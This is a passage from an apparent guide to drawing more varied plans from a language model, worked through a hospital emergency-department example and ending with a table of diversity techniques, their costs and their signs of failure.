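| Short-stay ward | Ward beds | Ward staff | High | 66 | 96 | 76 | 76 |
| Staff moved to busiest hours | Staff hours | Department staff | Low | 65 | 85 | 85 | **85** |
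| Symptom tablets | Sorting at the door | Department staff | Low | 64 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Evening clinic | Arrivals | Local doctors | High | 58 | 88 | **88** | In set |

The short-stay ward is nearly chosen second, but its value drops by 20 points once the set contains another ward plan. By quality alone, it would have been chosen over the evening clinic. Choosing the clinic instead lowers the set's average quality from 68.3 to 66.3 and adds a plan that reduces arrivals. The clinic is chosen at any weight above 12, so the result doesn't depend on the weight being exactly 30.

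A ward nurse then writes a plan without seeing the others, because Dong and Yakura found that people who start from AI suggestions produce more uniform ideas. The nurse has noticed that patients who are ready to leave often wait hours for their medicines, and proposes putting a pharmacist on the wards. None of the 12 AI drafts mentioned medicines. The managers reserve a place for the nurse's plan in the final set, regardless of how much it differs from the others.

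For the control, the managers run the plain prompt 12 times and put the drafts through the same steps. The person who rates the plans doesn't know which prompt produced them. Suppose the control drafts average 68 points and the best scores 74, while the diversified drafts average 61 and the best scores 72. The techniques have lowered the average by 7 points and the best score by 2. After merging, however, the control contains only triage and rota plans.

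The managers can avoid the 2-point loss by replacing the 72-point triage plan with the control's 74-point one and keeping the rest of the set. They still need some extra drafts and time to read them, which is worthwhile if their records show that the wards are the bottleneck, because the set has two plans for the wards and the control has none. One control can be unusually good or bad by luck, so the managers should run a second before they drop a technique.

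The table below can help them decide which techniques to try and when to stop using one.

| Technique | What it changes | Cost | Typical failure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | How often the model picks unlikely words | More spoiled drafts | New wording, invalid steps | Errors increase but categories don't |
| List in one reply | Each plan follows the earlier ones | Shorter, weaker plans | One plan under several names | Later plans lack costs and staffing |
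| Further requests | Same as a list, with a full reply per plan | One call per plan | Small changes to the first plan | Action lists match once names do |
| Draft-then-revise | Separates finding ideas from writing them up | A few extra calls and a manual check | The model counts renamed plans as different | A person finds fewer groups than the model |
| Shuffled brief | The order in which the model meets the facts | Preparing each version | No effect on a habit learned in training | Every order gives the same plan |
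| Personas | The planner's starting point | One session per persona | A new voice for the same plan | Different personas differ no more than repeat runs |
| Changed premise | The assumed cause of the delay | Someone must supply and check the premise | A plan for a problem the hospital doesn't have | Records contradict the premise |
| Devil's advocate | The weak points of the leading plan | A critique and a revision | The planner drops sound steps | The planner accepts an objection known to be false |
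| Dialectical inquiry | The leading plan's assumptions | A list of assumptions and a new session | The opponent reverses a minor assumption | The rival would fail in the same conditions |
| Quality-diversity search | Which plans survive | Many drafts, each needing a score | Overrated plans fill the grid | Scores rise but a new evaluator sees no improvement |
| Different models | Training data and post-training | Weaker models can lower the average | Shared blind spots | Models get the same past cases wrong |
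| Different records | The evidence each planner sees | Preparing the data | Each planner blames what its records show | Another planner's records contradict the plan |
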